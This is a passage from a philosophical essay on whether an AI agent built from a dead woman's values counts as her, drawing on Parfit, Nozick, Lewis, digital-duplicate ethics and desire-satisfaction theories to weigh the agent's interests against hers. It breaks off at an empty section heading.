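Some philosophers distrust stories like this. In a discussion printed after Parfit's *A Response* (1987), Robin Attfield objected that the story assumes the traveller and the replica are the same person, and doubted that this assumption is coherent. *The Tale Parfit Tells* (Read, 2015) uses *The Prestige*, a novel and film about rival magicians, to challenge both the method and the moral of the Branch-Line Case. Parfit defends the cases on the grounds that they reveal what we believe about ourselves. Most people have a definite opinion about whether to press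 the button in the booth. That seems a good reason to tell the story, but it leaves open whether those opinions are true.

### Who counts as Ada?

According to some theories, a person lasts only as long as a particular physical thing does, such as a brain or body. Parfit describes a version on which enough of the brain must continue to exist as the brain of a living person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2014) describes a related view, animalism, on which each of us is a human organism and persists as animals do. *Plenitude, Pluralism and Neo-Lockean Persons* explains that in Eric Olson's strong form of animalism, psychology is irrelevant to whether we persist. On any of these theories, the agent isn't Ada because none of her brain or body went into it. This would be true even if the engineers had copied her entire mind.

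Psychological theories define personal identity by how a later person's mental life depends on an earlier one's. Parfit counts direct connections, such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or continuing to hold a belief or desire. When enough of these hold from one day to the next, they form a strong connection, and a chain of strong connections can link people to earlier selves they hardly remember. On such a theory, a later person is Ada if an unbroken chain leads back to her, the chain has the right kind of cause, and it hasn't branched into two people.

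Philosophers disagree about the right kind of cause. If the cause has to be the normal one, Ada's brain must continue to exist, so a complete copy of her mind on a computer wouldn't be her. If any reliable cause will do, a single complete copy made as she died would be her. Parfit compares this to an artificial eye that gives its owner accurate visual experiences by unusual means, which he says is just as good as seeing even if we refuse to call it "seeing".

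Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a later person is the same person as an earlier one if they continue the earlier person more closely than any rival does, and closely enough. The dying man on Earth therefore has a better claim to be the traveller than the replica has, because he has the old body as well as the old mind. Slors (2004) points out in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited* that this view allows a human being to split but doesn't allow one person to become two. The view also makes a person's identity depend partly on who else exists.

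So on Nozick's view, as on theories that rule out branching, it could matter that a copy starts work only after the person dies. Ada was her own closest continuer while she was alive, but after her death the agent may have no serious rival. The agent must still be close enough to Ada to count as her. Otherwise, everyone who died would survive as whoever had picked up the most from them, who in Ada's case is probably Mia.

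Future discoveries might bear on whether a copy takes the original person's place. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, compares current knowledge of the subject with what people knew about fatherhood before genetics. If a mother had had several recent partners, and everyone accepted the one who acted as the father, there might have seemed to be no further question about whether he *was* the father. The discovery of DNA showed that there was one, and many people, though not all, care about the answer. Kent thinks that a future science of consciousness might similarly show that an emulation on an ordinary computer isn't the person, or that someone can have only one successor even when two are functionally identical. Nobody has discovered either, but the example is a good reason not to assume that today's list of theories is complete.

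### Is identity what matters?

Parfit came to think that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, whether or not the replica is the same person. He thought people are worrying about the wrong thing when they ask who the replica is.

One argument for this, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, is about brain surgery. Imagine that each half of a man's brain could support a normal mental life. Surgeons destroy one half and move the other into a new body just like the old one. He survives, since people have survived losing the use of half their brain. In a second version, the surgeons move both halves, each into its own new body. The two people who wake up can't both be him, because they are two people, and nothing could make him one rather than the other, so he is neither. But his relation to each of them is the same as his relation to the single survivor, which was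 as good as survival. The only change is that there are now two of them, so nothing in that relation is missing.

Parfit compares this to a community in which children have always been born as twins and suffer badly if they grow up alone. One year some parents have triplets. Strictly speaking, none of the triplets has a twin, but it would be silly to grieve over this, since each has two siblings instead of one.

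Parfit's other argument involves a single patient. Suppose every cell in someone's brain has a fatal defect, and surgeons can replace them all with healthy replicas. They can do this in a hundred operations, replacing a hundredth of the brain each time, or they can remove the whole brain first and then put in all the new cells. If survival requires the same brain, the patient survives the first procedure, as a ship survives the gradual replacement of its planks, but dies in the second. Yet both procedures put the same new cells in the same places, and they differ only in the order of removing and inserting. Parfit argues that this order can't matter in itself, and that since the patient's "death" consists in nothing more than this difference, the "death" can't matter either.

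Mark Johnston replied that the reasoning can run the other way. Staying alive matters, he argued, so the order of surgery matters because it determines whether the patient lives or dies. Parfit answered that this treats language as more important than reality, because once we know what will happen to the cells and to the patient's mental life, the only question left is which words to use. That is persuasive about the surgery, but less obviously true in general. A signature is only ink, but it can matter a great deal that it makes a document Ada's will. Parfit might say that what matters there is what people do as a result.

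David Lewis agreed that psychological continuity and connectedness matter, but he wanted to keep the common-sense view that identity matters too. In his account, a stage is a short stretch of a person's life, and a person is a whole series of connected stages. The lecture handout *Lewis* (2001) reports his view that someone has what matters if there are later stages whose experiences, thoughts, beliefs, desires and traits of character are suitable successors to their own. Two people can share stages, much as two roads can share a stretch before a fork. If a man is going to divide, there were two men all along, who shared every stage until the division. Lewis could then say that whenever stages have the connections that matter, they belong to one person.

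In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit objected that on this view the wrong man survives. If one of the two dies shortly after the division and the other lives for decades, the dead man's earlier stages belong to someone who survives, but that person isn't him.

Lewis (1983) answered in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* that the two men share their thoughts before the division, so neither can wish for only his own survival. They can only wish "let us survive". This could mean "let at least one of us survive", which comes true, or "let all of us survive", which doesn't. But if they wanted the second, the man who lives for decades would also have failed to get what he wanted, and he plainly has what matters.

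Lewis adds an example from a novel by Justin Leiber, in which a company sells a kind of survival insurance. The company records its customers' minds from time to time, and if a customer dies in an accident, it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Anyone who would be happy with this, or whose only worry is about the new body, mainly wants at least one of "us" to survive.

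That deals fairly well with wishes people have before the recording, but not with those of the traveller who has already left the booth with a damaged heart. He and the replica no longer share any stages, so his wish to live is only about him, and it won't come true. Ada was in the same position if she lived for some weeks after her last interview, since her wish to survive could then be about her alone.

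### When the copy contains only values

Ada's engineers wrote down only what she cared about and never scanned her brain. An adopter made from their file wants the river to be clean but has no memory of it. It also lacks her sense of humour and an idea for chapter ten that she never told anyone.

Two strangers who want all the same things are still two people, and neither survives through the other. Psychological theories of personal identity require a later state to depend on the earlier one in the right way. Parfit describes a climber who was knocked out in an accident. His companion shouted something just before the fall and later tells him what it was. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but this isn't a memory because the impression comes from what his companion told him. In his reply to Lewis, Parfit says that, as things are, the relation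 that matters doesn't hold between different people.

The adopter differs somewhat from a stranger because Ada's desire for a clean river caused its own. If any reliable cause is enough, this might count as her desire continuing. But something similar is true of Mia, who wants the river clean because she grew up hearing about it, and of a few people who read the pamphlet. It is hard to see why a desire the agent acquired through interviews and a file should be part of Ada's survival if one Mia acquired at the kitchen table isn't. Someone could accept that both are, much as people say that a teacher lives on in her pupils, which is perhaps slightly truer than they think. Otherwise, it seems better to say that telling someone what one wants can produce a new desire with the same content, and that neither Mia nor the agent has any of Ada's desires.

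Even if the adopter's values count toward making it the same person, they contribute little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 4,000 direct connections hold between Ada on Monday and Ada on Tuesday, and that 200 of these are lasting values. Parfit suggests that half the usual number of connections would be enough for the later person to be the same, which here means 2,000. He doubted that anyone could say precisely how many are enough, but an adopter with all of Ada's lasting values would have only 200 of those 2,000.

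One reply is that values should count for more than other connections, because caring about Mia is a bigger part of who Ada is than remembering Monday's breakfast. If each value counted as much as 19 ordinary connections, her 200 values would weigh 3,800, as much as her other 3,800 connections together, and the adopter would reach half of the total. But with that weighting, a woman who lost her faith, her politics and her ambitions in one week, while keeping every memory and habit, would barely count as having survived, which is an odd result.

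Parfit's Combined Spectrum, from the same book, shows roughly where the adopter belongs. In each successive case, surgeons replace a larger share of a man's cells with cells like those of Greta Garbo at thirty. At one end they replace nothing, and at the other they destroy him and make a replica of Garbo. Just before that end, the person who wakes up is like Garbo except for a few of the man's habits and desires. Parfit thinks the question "Is that him?" has no answer in the middle of the range, much as there may be no answer to whether a club that starts meeting again after some years is the old club or a new one. The adopter has some of Ada's desires and none of her cells, so it falls outside the middle, very close to the end where none of the original person remains.

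Whether Ada partly survives in the adopter depends on whether a theory allows degrees of survival. Parfit (1973) holds that personal identity is all-or-nothing only in its logic and has degrees in its nature. Some philosophers go further and argue that a later person can be partly the same person as an earlier one. On that view, the adopter might be Ada to some very small degree. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) explains that for Lewis direct connections are necessary both for identity and for what matters, whereas on the standard psychological theory a chain of connections is enough. The adopter does badly on both tests, because it has few direct connections to Ada and the chain breaks where the engineers made the file.

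| View | A single complete copy of Ada's mind, made as she died | An adopter with only her values |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily theories and animalism | Not Ada | Not Ada |
| Psychological continuity, normal cause required | Not Ada | Not Ada |
| Psychological continuity, any reliable cause | Ada | Not Ada, because there are too few connections |
| Nozick's closest continuer | Ada, if a copy can be close enough | Not Ada, because it isn't close enough |
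| Survival in degrees | Ada to a high degree, if the cause doesn't matter | Ada to a very low degree, at most |
| Parfit on what matters | About as good as survival, whoever it is | A small part of what matters, at most |

That covers only one of Ada's reasons for wanting to live. Parfit distinguishes direct concern about our own future, such as the dread of pain or death, from derivative concern, which comes from caring about other things. Someone may want to stay active to finish a project or protect their children. A values-only copy can do a lot to satisfy derivative concern. If Ada wanted ten more years mainly to keep after the mill, a good agent gives her much of what she wanted those years for. But the copy does almost nothing about her dread of dying, and she couldn't look forward to its afternoons by the river as she would to her own. Parfit says he wouldn't look forward even to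 the life of a full replica.

He also thought that accepting his view would weaken direct concern but not derivative concern. If he was right, someone who accepted it would still want things from the future, but more of what they wanted would involve their projects and loved ones, so a copy of their values would leave out less of it.

### People who would be happy with a copy

In *What counts as death?*, Karnofsky is more relaxed than most people about being replaced. He thinks that he stops existing at every moment and that a new person takes over. On this view, his future selves are strictly other people, but he cares about them as he does about friends, because they share his personality, relationships and projects. If someone vaporised him and built a copy elsewhere, he would regard it as teleporting and wouldn't mind.

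A copy of Karnofsky would have his memories and know his friends, but an adopter of his values might not. His view allows for partial cases. If someone split his brain and joined each half to half of another person's, he would care about the two results more than about a stranger but less than about himself an hour from now. An adopter presumably falls somewhere on that scale. In a footnote, Karnofsky says that he doesn't mind so much whether his future selves exist, and cares more that the stories, projects and relationships he is part of don't end. An adopter could continue many of his projects but could hardly keep up a friendship that depended on shared memories.

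He recommends trying the belief for a week and predicts that people who expect to be terrified will soon feel normal. Perhaps they will, but that would show only that people can live with the belief. Ada could also get used to thinking of the agent as herself even if it weren't her.

People feel differently about this, as an online discussion about AI showed. One participant had proposed making powerful AI by imitating particular people's minds, in effect uploading them. They cared somewhat more about their own mind going on to learn things, prove theorems and seed planets with life than about a typical human mind doing so. A powerful model of them would satisfy their values much better than a powerful alien system would, unless that system uploaded them straight away. Another participant asked about people who want to be powerful or clever *themselves* and don't care whether a copy is, and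 also mentioned people whose values are less personal, who would be fine with a friendly outside system that took over and ensured a good outcome for everyone.

Ada shares the attitudes of all these people. Any competent system will do for the river, but not for finishing her novel. The campaign falls in between. She might like the idea of something modelled on her continuing it, rather than a law firm's software, without thinking that she would be there to see it.

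Someone who wants power for themselves, rather than for a model of them, is not necessarily confused about identity. If the model exists while they are still alive, it is a separate person, like Parfit's replica on Mars, and it could have power while they had none. They would have more reason to doubt this distinction if the model were complete and they died when it was made. If Parfit is right, the only remaining disagreement may then be about whether to call the model the same person.

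The participant with the uploading plan also suspected that a person's values are about as complex as their whole mind, and that evaluating them exactly would therefore require running the mind. If so, a complete copy of Ada's values would have to be a copy of most of Ada, and the left-hand column of the table would apply to it. The engineers' file is more like an extract. They can't consistently call it complete to show that it is faithful, then call it a mere list when someone asks whether they have brought her back.

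### Filling her role for other people

Before she died, Ada sat on the town's river committee. The committee needs someone who cares about the river, reads the reports and isn't afraid of the mill's owners. An adopter might do this very well, perhaps better than Ada, who tended to lose her temper, even if nobody on the committee believes it is her.

Ada was also Mia's mother. An agent that wants Mia to be safe can pay her rent, warn her about a dangerous boyfriend and drive her to hospital, and it would be a good guardian. Kent notes that some people think of parenthood as a role someone takes on rather than a biological relationship, so perhaps an agent could become a kind of parent to Mia. But it would be a second parent, like a stepmother, and it wouldn't have sat up with Mia when she had measles, as Ada did.

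Even a complete copy doesn't take on everything that comes with a person's place, such as their guilt. Parfit imagines that the traveller had committed a crime and that the police catch his replica, Backup. The judge gives Backup a life sentence because he has all the normal psychological connections to the criminal. Backup protests that he can't deserve punishment for something that happened before he existed, and most people would side with him. Parfit thought this showed that most of us believe in some deep further fact that carries guilt, and that if there is no such fact, nobody ever deserves punishment. We don't have to accept that conclusion to see that Ada's agent can pay her debts without being guilty of anything she did. The same is true of the agent that a participant in Hu and Long's project wanted to keep making repayments.

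In 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm introduced the term "digital duplicates" for digital recreations of real people that are partial and at least semi-autonomous. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) gives examples ranging from chatbots that impersonate the dead to the "digital twin" that Zoom has said people will be able to send to meetings. In one study, researchers made a model that wrote like the philosopher Daniel Dennett and tested whether experts on his work could tell its answers from his.

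Duplicates like these mostly copy how a person talks, so one could sound just like Ada without caring about anything. An adopter copies what the person wants, and it could share all of Ada's values while sounding nothing like her. Mia would probably find the duplicate more like her mother, though the adopter would be better for the river.

Danaher and Nyholm say it is permissible to make and use a duplicate if the person consents, it does at least a little good, others know what they are dealing with, the risks have been appropriately reduced, and there is no reason to think the situation calls for real, authentic presence. Kozlovski and Makhortykh illustrate the last condition with a Google advertisement in which a father asks a chatbot to help his daughter write a fan letter to an Olympic hurdler. Viewers objected so strongly that Google withdrew it. A fan letter is worth getting because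 a fan wrote it, even if a chatbot could write it better. By that test, the agent can take Ada's place at the committee but not at Mia's wedding, though Mia might still like the agent to be there.

### Why a person may be irreplaceable

Suppose the mill's owners offer to drain the river and dig a new one, slightly cleaner and with more trout. If Ada cared only about the good things a river provides, she should accept. She would probably be appalled, because she loved *this* river. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we can reasonably value a particular thing as the thing it is, and not only for the value it carries. Someone who values things this way will sometimes turn down a replacement that is just as good or a little better, without misjudging how good the replacement is.

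Christopher Grau has argued that the people we love are irreplaceable. A natural explanation is that love is partly about a shared history. A replica of Ada could have the same smile and tell the same stories, but it didn't bring Mia up, and nothing can change that now. The philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that irreplaceable value comes from properties that nothing else could come to have. Being the one who brought Mia up seems to be such a property.

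This isn't the same as being scarce. A stamp may be worth a fortune because only one is known to exist, and its price will collapse if someone finds a drawer full of them, even though the stamp itself hasn't changed. In *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem*, Danaher and Nyholm ask whether duplicates could reduce a person's value in a similar way. Many ethicists think that scarcity adds to the value of a life or of parts of it, and duplicates help people overcome their scarcity. In *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) imagine that millions of people have downloaded a chatbot that imitates someone well enough to fool even close friends and family. They ask whether this person is now less scarce and therefore less valuable.

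The proposal drew much criticism. *There is No Scarcity Problem* (2024) concludes that the argument does not support the thesis. In *Avatars and the value of human uniqueness*, Sweeney argues that avatars can't make people less scarce but can undermine the value of their uniqueness. Replying to critics in *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity* (2024), Nyholm explains that he and Danaher were interested in people both as unique individuals and as scarce resources.

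Separating Ada's value as a resource from her value as Mia's mother removes much of the worry about her. As a resource, she was scarce because she was the only woman in the town who understood dye chemistry and would talk to anyone about it. A thousand copies would benefit the town by making her knowledge far easier to get, and the town might then pay less for an hour of her time. Her value as Mia's mother never depended on scarcity, so Mia wouldn't love her less because a thousand programs like her existed.

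Relationships may be a harder case, and Voinea and colleagues introduce the idea of "relational scarcity" to discuss them. Mia presumably valued a long phone call partly because Ada had only so many evenings and had spent one on her. A program that can talk to ten thousand people at once gives up nothing by talking to Mia. So even a very good duplicate's calls would lack something her mother's had, though Mia might well be glad of the conversation.

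### The view that only the qualities matter

Other philosophers think a person is valuable for their qualities, and that the same qualities can exist more than once. They distinguish types from tokens. The word "banana" contains three tokens of the letter *a*, all of one type. Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues that uploading loses the token, the particular person who went into the scanner, but saves the type, and that saving the type may be worth losing the token. On that view, a good enough copy of Ada would preserve most of what was valuable about her.

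Anyone who thinks that the deceived businessman's life was going badly can't dismiss Mia's loss merely because she doesn't feel it. The opposing view still has some appeal. If a machine replaced Ada with a perfect replica one night and nobody ever found out, every breakfast afterwards would be as happy as before, and it can seem superstitious to insist that something terrible had happened to the household.

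Cases where the original and the copy exist together give a stronger reason to resist the view. In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, a man is dying on Earth while his replica lives on Mars. The replica preserves the type, so if only the type mattered, nothing irreplaceable would be lost when the man died. His wife would probably disagree. She might be glad of the replica and even come to love him, and still grieve for the dying man. A defender of the view could say that she is under an illusion, as Parfit thought we all are about our own survival. But her grief doesn't seem to depend on a theory about souls, since it is enough that she married this man and not his replica.

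A psychological theory of personal identity needn't imply that only qualities matter. According to the course notes *Reading Williams* (1999), Bernard Williams and Anthony Quinton had rival criteria of personal identity, and each thought his own best explained why it makes sense to care about particular people. So someone can think that Ada could survive as a program and still hold that Mia loves Ada herself, not whatever resembles her.

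This dispute makes little difference for the agent that the engineers built. Mia may love her mother as a particular person, in which case no copy can replace her. Even if Mia loves only her mother's qualities, those include a voice, a temper, a way of telling stories and thirty years of memories, and the engineers recorded almost none of them.

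## Who benefits when the copy gets what it wants?

When the mill installs its filter, the clean river satisfies both Ada's desire and the adopter's. If getting what we want is good for us, the filter could be good for Ada, for the adopter, or for both. We need to know which before we can judge how well the copying has served Ada by how well the adopter is doing.

### Two readings of desire satisfactionism

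The claim that it is good for Ada to get what she wants can mean two things. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, calls them the object view and the combo view, using the philosopher Ben Bradley's names. On the object view, the clean river itself is good for Ada because she wants it. On the combo view, which Lukas holds, the combination of her desire and the clean river is good for her.

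Once the adopter exists, there are two such combinations, one of Ada's desire and the clean river, and one of the adopter's desire and the clean river. Each is good for whoever has the desire in it. Only Ada's combination would exist if the engineers had lost the file, and only the adopter's would exist if they had mixed up two files and given the adopter a love of rivers that Ada never had.

The object view counts one good thing, the clean river, where the combo view counts two, but this doesn't bring Ada and the adopter closer together. The river is good for Ada because she wanted it clean, and good for the adopter because the adopter wants it clean. Similarly, one goal can be good for two football fans without either enjoying it on the other's behalf.

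Van Weelden grants that the two views may agree completely about how well off everyone is, but he thinks the object view gives the better explanation. Suppose Evangeline wants to meet the actor William Shatner. She cares about meeting him, and may be indifferent to the more complicated fact that she wants to meet him and does. On the combo view, then, what is good for her is something she may not care about, which is awkward for a theory meant to start from what people care about. To show that being right about how well off people are isn't enough, he invents a theory on which what is good for each of us is whatever Shatner wants us to have. This theory is absurd, but if Shatner wants everyone to have exactly what they themselves want, it agrees with desire satisfactionism about how well off everyone is.

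That seems right about Ada, who cared about the trout, not about having her desire satisfied. The difference between the views matters little while desires stay fixed and only the world changes. It matters more when someone can create new desires, as the engineers did, because on the combo view each new desire that comes true is another good thing.

### Could the adopter stand in for Ada?

Some defenders of posthumous harm look for something that can be harmed or benefited in the dead person's place. The adopter looks like a better candidate than an abstract object. It exists, and it wants what Ada wanted because she wanted it. The benefit would also have a sensible date, since the adopter is there on the day the filter starts working.

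*The interests of the dead* sets out a disagreement about whether a person's interests can survive their death. Feinberg thought some do, and compared them to the debts and claims of the person's estate. Ernest Partridge replied that interests require someone to have them, and that after death there is no longer anyone. The adopter might seem to resolve this disagreement, because the engineers could answer Partridge that the machine now has those interests.

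Some of Heathwood's doubts about abstract stand-ins also apply to the adopter. The adopter may be able to fare well or badly if that requires only having desires, but not if it also requires consciousness and the adopter isn't conscious. But an agent with only Ada's values is almost certainly not Ada, so the proposal depends on showing that benefiting the adopter still benefits Ada.

It is hard to see how an adopter's benefit could also be Ada's. Suppose the engineers had finished ten years earlier and made fifty adopters, and the mill had installed the filter while Ada was alive. If each adopter's benefit were also hers, she would have benefited fifty-one times from one clean river. That is plainly wrong, and her death doesn't seem to make it right, since it doesn't change how the adopters are related to her.

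The adopter may also pick up desires of its own, such as a desire for a faster computer. Nobody would say that Ada benefits when the computer arrives. A defender could answer that only the desires that came from Ada count. But then the stand-in is a set of desires rather than the agent that holds them, which is the early view that Feinberg gave up.

The comparison with an estate doesn't help much either. A court can let someone sue the mill on behalf of Ada's estate, and may one day let the adopter do so. This would settle who can act for the estate and where the money goes, but it wouldn't make Ada better off when the adopter gets its computer. The simplest view is that the adopter's benefit is its own, just as Mia's is hers, even though Mia also wants the river clean because of her mother. Ada may also benefit, if anything can benefit the dead, but only because her own desire is satisfied.

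An executor doesn't raise this problem in the same way, because it doesn't want a clean river. The only desire for one is Ada's. At most, the executor wants to do as she wished, which is a different desire.

### Two worlds

If the adopter's benefits are its own, we have to decide how to weigh them against Ada's. In the first of two possible worlds, Ada lives and gets all three things she wanted. In the second, someone painlessly kills her before she finishes the novel, and the engineers start an adopter that wants the river to be clean, Mia to be safe and Ada's novel to exist. The river becomes clean, Mia is safe, and the adopter finishes the book, but Ada's desire to finish it herself is frustrated.

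The desires have the same strengths as before: 8 for the river, 10 for Mia and 6 for the novel. We assume for now that events after Ada's death can satisfy or frustrate her desires, and that she has no separate wish to stay alive.

Three views disagree about these worlds. The first adds up everyone's satisfied desires and subtracts the frustrated ones. On the second, Christoph Fehige's antifrustrationism, frustrated desires are bad, but a satisfied desire is no better than having no desire. The third is a person-affecting view, on which one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, quotes Jan Narveson's slogan for such views, which favour "making people happy" but are "neutral about making happy people". In the version used here, nobody is better off for having come into existence.

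| | Ada lives | The adopter replaces Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's score | 8 + 10 + 6 = 24 | 8 + 10 − 6 = 12 |
| Adopter's score | (no adopter) | 8 + 10 + 6 = 24 |
| Adding everything up | 24 | 36 |
| Counting only frustration | 0 | −6 |
| Person-affecting view | Better for Ada | Worse for Ada, better for nobody |

Adding everything up favours killing Ada, because the sum counts the river and Mia's safety twice in the second world, where each satisfies two desires. Giving Ada a wish to stay alive, with a strength of 15, reverses the result, with the first world scoring 39 and the second 21. But a second adopter made from the same file would raise the second world's score to 45, and making one takes almost no resources.

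Fehige's view gets a better result. When the wish to stay alive is counted, the first world scores 0 and the second −21, and adding contented adopters cannot raise the second score. The person-affecting view also favours letting Ada live, however many adopters the engineers make.

These results change if nothing after Ada's death can satisfy or frustrate her desires. Her score in the second world is then 0, and the frustration there is also 0, since a painless death leaves her with no desire that can still be frustrated. If she has no wish to stay alive, adding everything up gives 24 in both worlds, and Fehige's view gives 0 in both. Even a strong wish to stay alive doesn't change Fehige's result, because that wish ends when she dies. Only the person-affecting view still clearly ranks the first world higher, because Ada scores 24 there instead of 0. So someone who accepts Fehige's view and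 denies posthumous harm needs another explanation of why killing her is wrong.

### Singer on replacing people

Peter Singer ran into this problem while writing about animals. He argued that killing an animal painlessly can be acceptable if it has no sense of its own future and another animal with an equally good life replaces it. He didn't want the same to be true of people. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart asked why it wouldn't be. He argued that if other people's preferences can outweigh someone's wish to live, new preferences created for that purpose should be able to as well.

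Singer's answer was that creating a preference opens a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying it only cancels the debit. We don't make ourselves thirsty because there is plenty of water. In an online discussion of his work, the philosopher Mark Bernstein asked how a preference utilitarian could object to being killed and replaced by a clone with more satisfied preferences. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, replied that satisfying the clone's preferences would only cancel the debits opened by creating it, so it couldn't make up for thwarting the preferences of the person who died. On this view the adopter's 24 becomes 0, as it does on Fehige's. But Singer admitted that the view has problems, and had become more open to the idea that some things are good whether or not anyone wants them.

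McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, agrees that people aren't replaceable but thinks the debit view fails. If satisfying a desire only cancels the debit of having it, then Ada's 24 also becomes 0. The best possible life is then no better than never having been born, and a life with a single frustrated desire is worse than never having been born. Thirst is also a misleading example, because a drink matters only to someone who is going to stay alive. Other desires give us a reason to stay alive, as Ada's novel did, and McMahan argues that forming and fulfilling such desires must be positively good for us if satisfying desires ever is.

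Singer tried to avoid the bleak conclusion by adding that happiness, love and knowledge are good regardless of anyone's preferences, which can make it worth bringing people into existence. McMahan replies that if such goods can outweigh frustrated preferences, then the happiness of enough new people can outweigh one person's wish to live, and people are replaceable after all. But if they never can, he says, then having children is wrong, because every child will have some preferences that go unmet. Singer doesn't seem able to avoid both results.

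### Swapping the desire and keeping the person

Someone could also leave Ada alive and change what she wants. Suppose a pill would replace her desire for a clean river with an equally strong desire for the river to stay as brown as it is now. The pill is cheaper than a filter, and Ada would score 8 either way. The person-affecting view gives no reason to object to the pill, because Ada is still the same person and her score is the same.

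In *Hidden Desires*, Yu (2022) discusses a similar case from Dale Dorsey. Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and has one set of tests left. She could take the tests and succeed, or take a pill that would make her want, just as strongly, to be the pilot she already is. Most people think that for her own sake she should take the tests, but the desire theory seems to imply that both options are equally good for her.

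The political philosopher Brian Barry thought desire theorists could avoid this by favouring "making desires satisfied" while staying neutral about "making satisfied desires". An example from Fehige supports him. If we paint a tree near the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red, we don't seem to have done her a favour. But Dietz shows how hard it is to turn Barry's slogan into a theory. Suppose a hypnotist makes someone want a copy of *The Song of Roland*. The hypnosis may have done her no good, but now that she wants the book, getting it seems to benefit her. A theory has to explain how satisfying her desire can be good for her when giving her a desire that will be satisfied isn't.

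Dorsey's solution relies on the object view. He thinks our reasons to act for our own sake come from the things we want independently of the action we are considering. Faith wants to be an astronaut, so she has a reason to take the tests. She has no such reason to take the pill, because being a pilot would be good for her only once she had taken it. Ada could refuse her pill on the same grounds.

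Dorsey's view seems too strict in some cases. Yu imagines a man who badly wants to be taller and can't be. If he could come to like his actual height, it seems he would have a reason to do so, but on Dorsey's view he wouldn't. Dietz adds that Dorsey accepts that a pill could make someone better off but denies that this gives them any reason to take it. A stricter form of the object view judges every possible situation by people's actual desires. A commentary in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service points out that this would mean giving people in other situations what we actually want, even if nobody there wants it.

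Yu thinks the cases leave out too much of the person's psychology. Faith probably also wants to keep the desires that are central to who she is, and doesn't want a drug to rearrange her mind. The pill would frustrate these desires, so the two options aren't equal. This argument is convincing for most real people, including Ada, who would be horrified by a pill that made her like the dye. It doesn't cover someone who lacks these further desires, but such a person would be strange enough that our reactions to Faith might not apply to them.

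The engineers could make the same swap in the file. An adopter that wants the river to stay brown would be satisfied from its first day, and would score as highly as one that wanted what Ada wanted and got it. Anyone who measured the project by the adopter's satisfaction would have to call this a success, even though the river would be no cleaner and Ada's desire would still be frustrated.

### Does a thousandfold copy have a thousandfold weight?

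Suppose the engineers make a thousand adopters instead of one, and the town has to choose between the river and the jobs at the mill. Forty workers want to keep their jobs, each with a strength of 20, for a total of 800. Ada's desire for a clean river has a strength of 8. A hundred adopters with desires as strong as hers would bring her side to 808, just enough to win, and a thousand would bring it to 8,008.

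Fehige's view doesn't prevent this. It gives the engineers no reason to make the adopters, but once the adopters exist, a dirty river would frustrate each of them. Singer's debit view doesn't prevent it either, because the debts are real once someone has incurred them. There is only one river, but the object view still doesn't count the thousand desires as one, because a clean river would be good for each adopter that wanted it.

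One way to reject this arithmetic is to deny that the value of identical copies adds up. In the forum post *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai imagines that we all live in a computer simulation, and that a hundred exact copies of it are running in step with each other. The organisation that runs them is almost out of money. It can keep one copy for certain and shut down the rest, or it can take a 1% chance of keeping all hundred and otherwise lose them all. The expected number of surviving copies is one in either case, so the two options are equally good if every copy has full value. Wei Dai prefers to keep one for certain, because extra identical copies don't seem to add much as long as one survives.

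One of the replies points out that ordinary caution doesn't explain this preference. People avoid fair gambles with money because their first hundred dollars are worth more to them than their last hundred. To explain Wei Dai's choice the same way, we would have to say why the first copy is worth more than the hundredth, which is the very question at issue.

Another commenter compares minds to books, and says two copies of one book aren't twice as important as one copy of a different, equally good book. If there were nine identical Bobs and one Alice, and eight of the ten had to die, this commenter would choose eight Bobs to die. But a book doesn't experience anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom the replies quote, finds it implausible that torturing someone would be less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed somewhere else. One dissenter finds it very intuitive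 that a hundred copies have a hundred times as much experience. Another would take the gamble, preferring a small chance of saving everyone to the certainty of killing ninety-nine people.

In another example from the replies, an AI at a cinema can see a film worth 100 units of value for 10 units. For 1,000 units, the cinema's owner will make ten thousand copies of the AI, show them all the film and then merge them back into one. If every copy's enjoyment counts in full, the offer is worth 10,000 × 100 − 1,000 = 999,000, compared with 90 for an ordinary ticket. The participant who proposed the example thinks a sane AI would decline, and suggests averaging over the copies, which makes the offer worth 100 − 1,000 = −900. Averaging gives a sensible result here, partly because the copies end up as one viewer with one memory of the film. It is less attractive when the copies stay separate, because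 some could suffer while the average was still high.

Even if Wei Dai is right about identical minds, this may not reduce the weight of the thousand adopters. The puzzle is about copies that have exactly the same experiences, and adopters that start from the same file soon have different experiences if they work in different offices and talk to different people. They still agree about the river, but so do the thousand human members of an angling club, and we count those members as separate people.

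A better objection to counting all the adopters is that they are easy to make. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, one participant notes that nobody has suggested identical twins should share a single vote, but we also can't make a million twins to win an election. They propose that all of a person's uploaded copies should share the one vote and the one share of moral consideration that the original person had. Under this rule, Ada and her thousand adopters would have 8 between them, and the workers would keep their jobs.

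This seems sensible as a rule for voting. It is less plausible as an account of how much each adopter can suffer or benefit, because that shouldn't depend on how many others the engineers made. Singer's reply to a different problem suggests how to separate the two. R. G. Frey had asked whether a preference utilitarian must count a rapist's desires. Singer answered that every desire counts at the most basic level, but that our laws and everyday moral rules should give such desires no weight, because the results are much better. A town could likewise accept that its adopters have interests and still refuse to let anyone win an argument by manufacturing more adopters, as the mill's owners could if they ordered ten thousand that want the dye to keep flowing.

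## What happens if the copy changes its mind?

Suppose the adopter writes to the mill for six years, then loses interest before anyone installs a filter. It now cares about bats and would rather spend Ada's money on them. Ada wanted a clean river until she died. Living people also stop wanting things, and philosophers disagree about whether their old desires still count.

### Music for a fiftieth birthday

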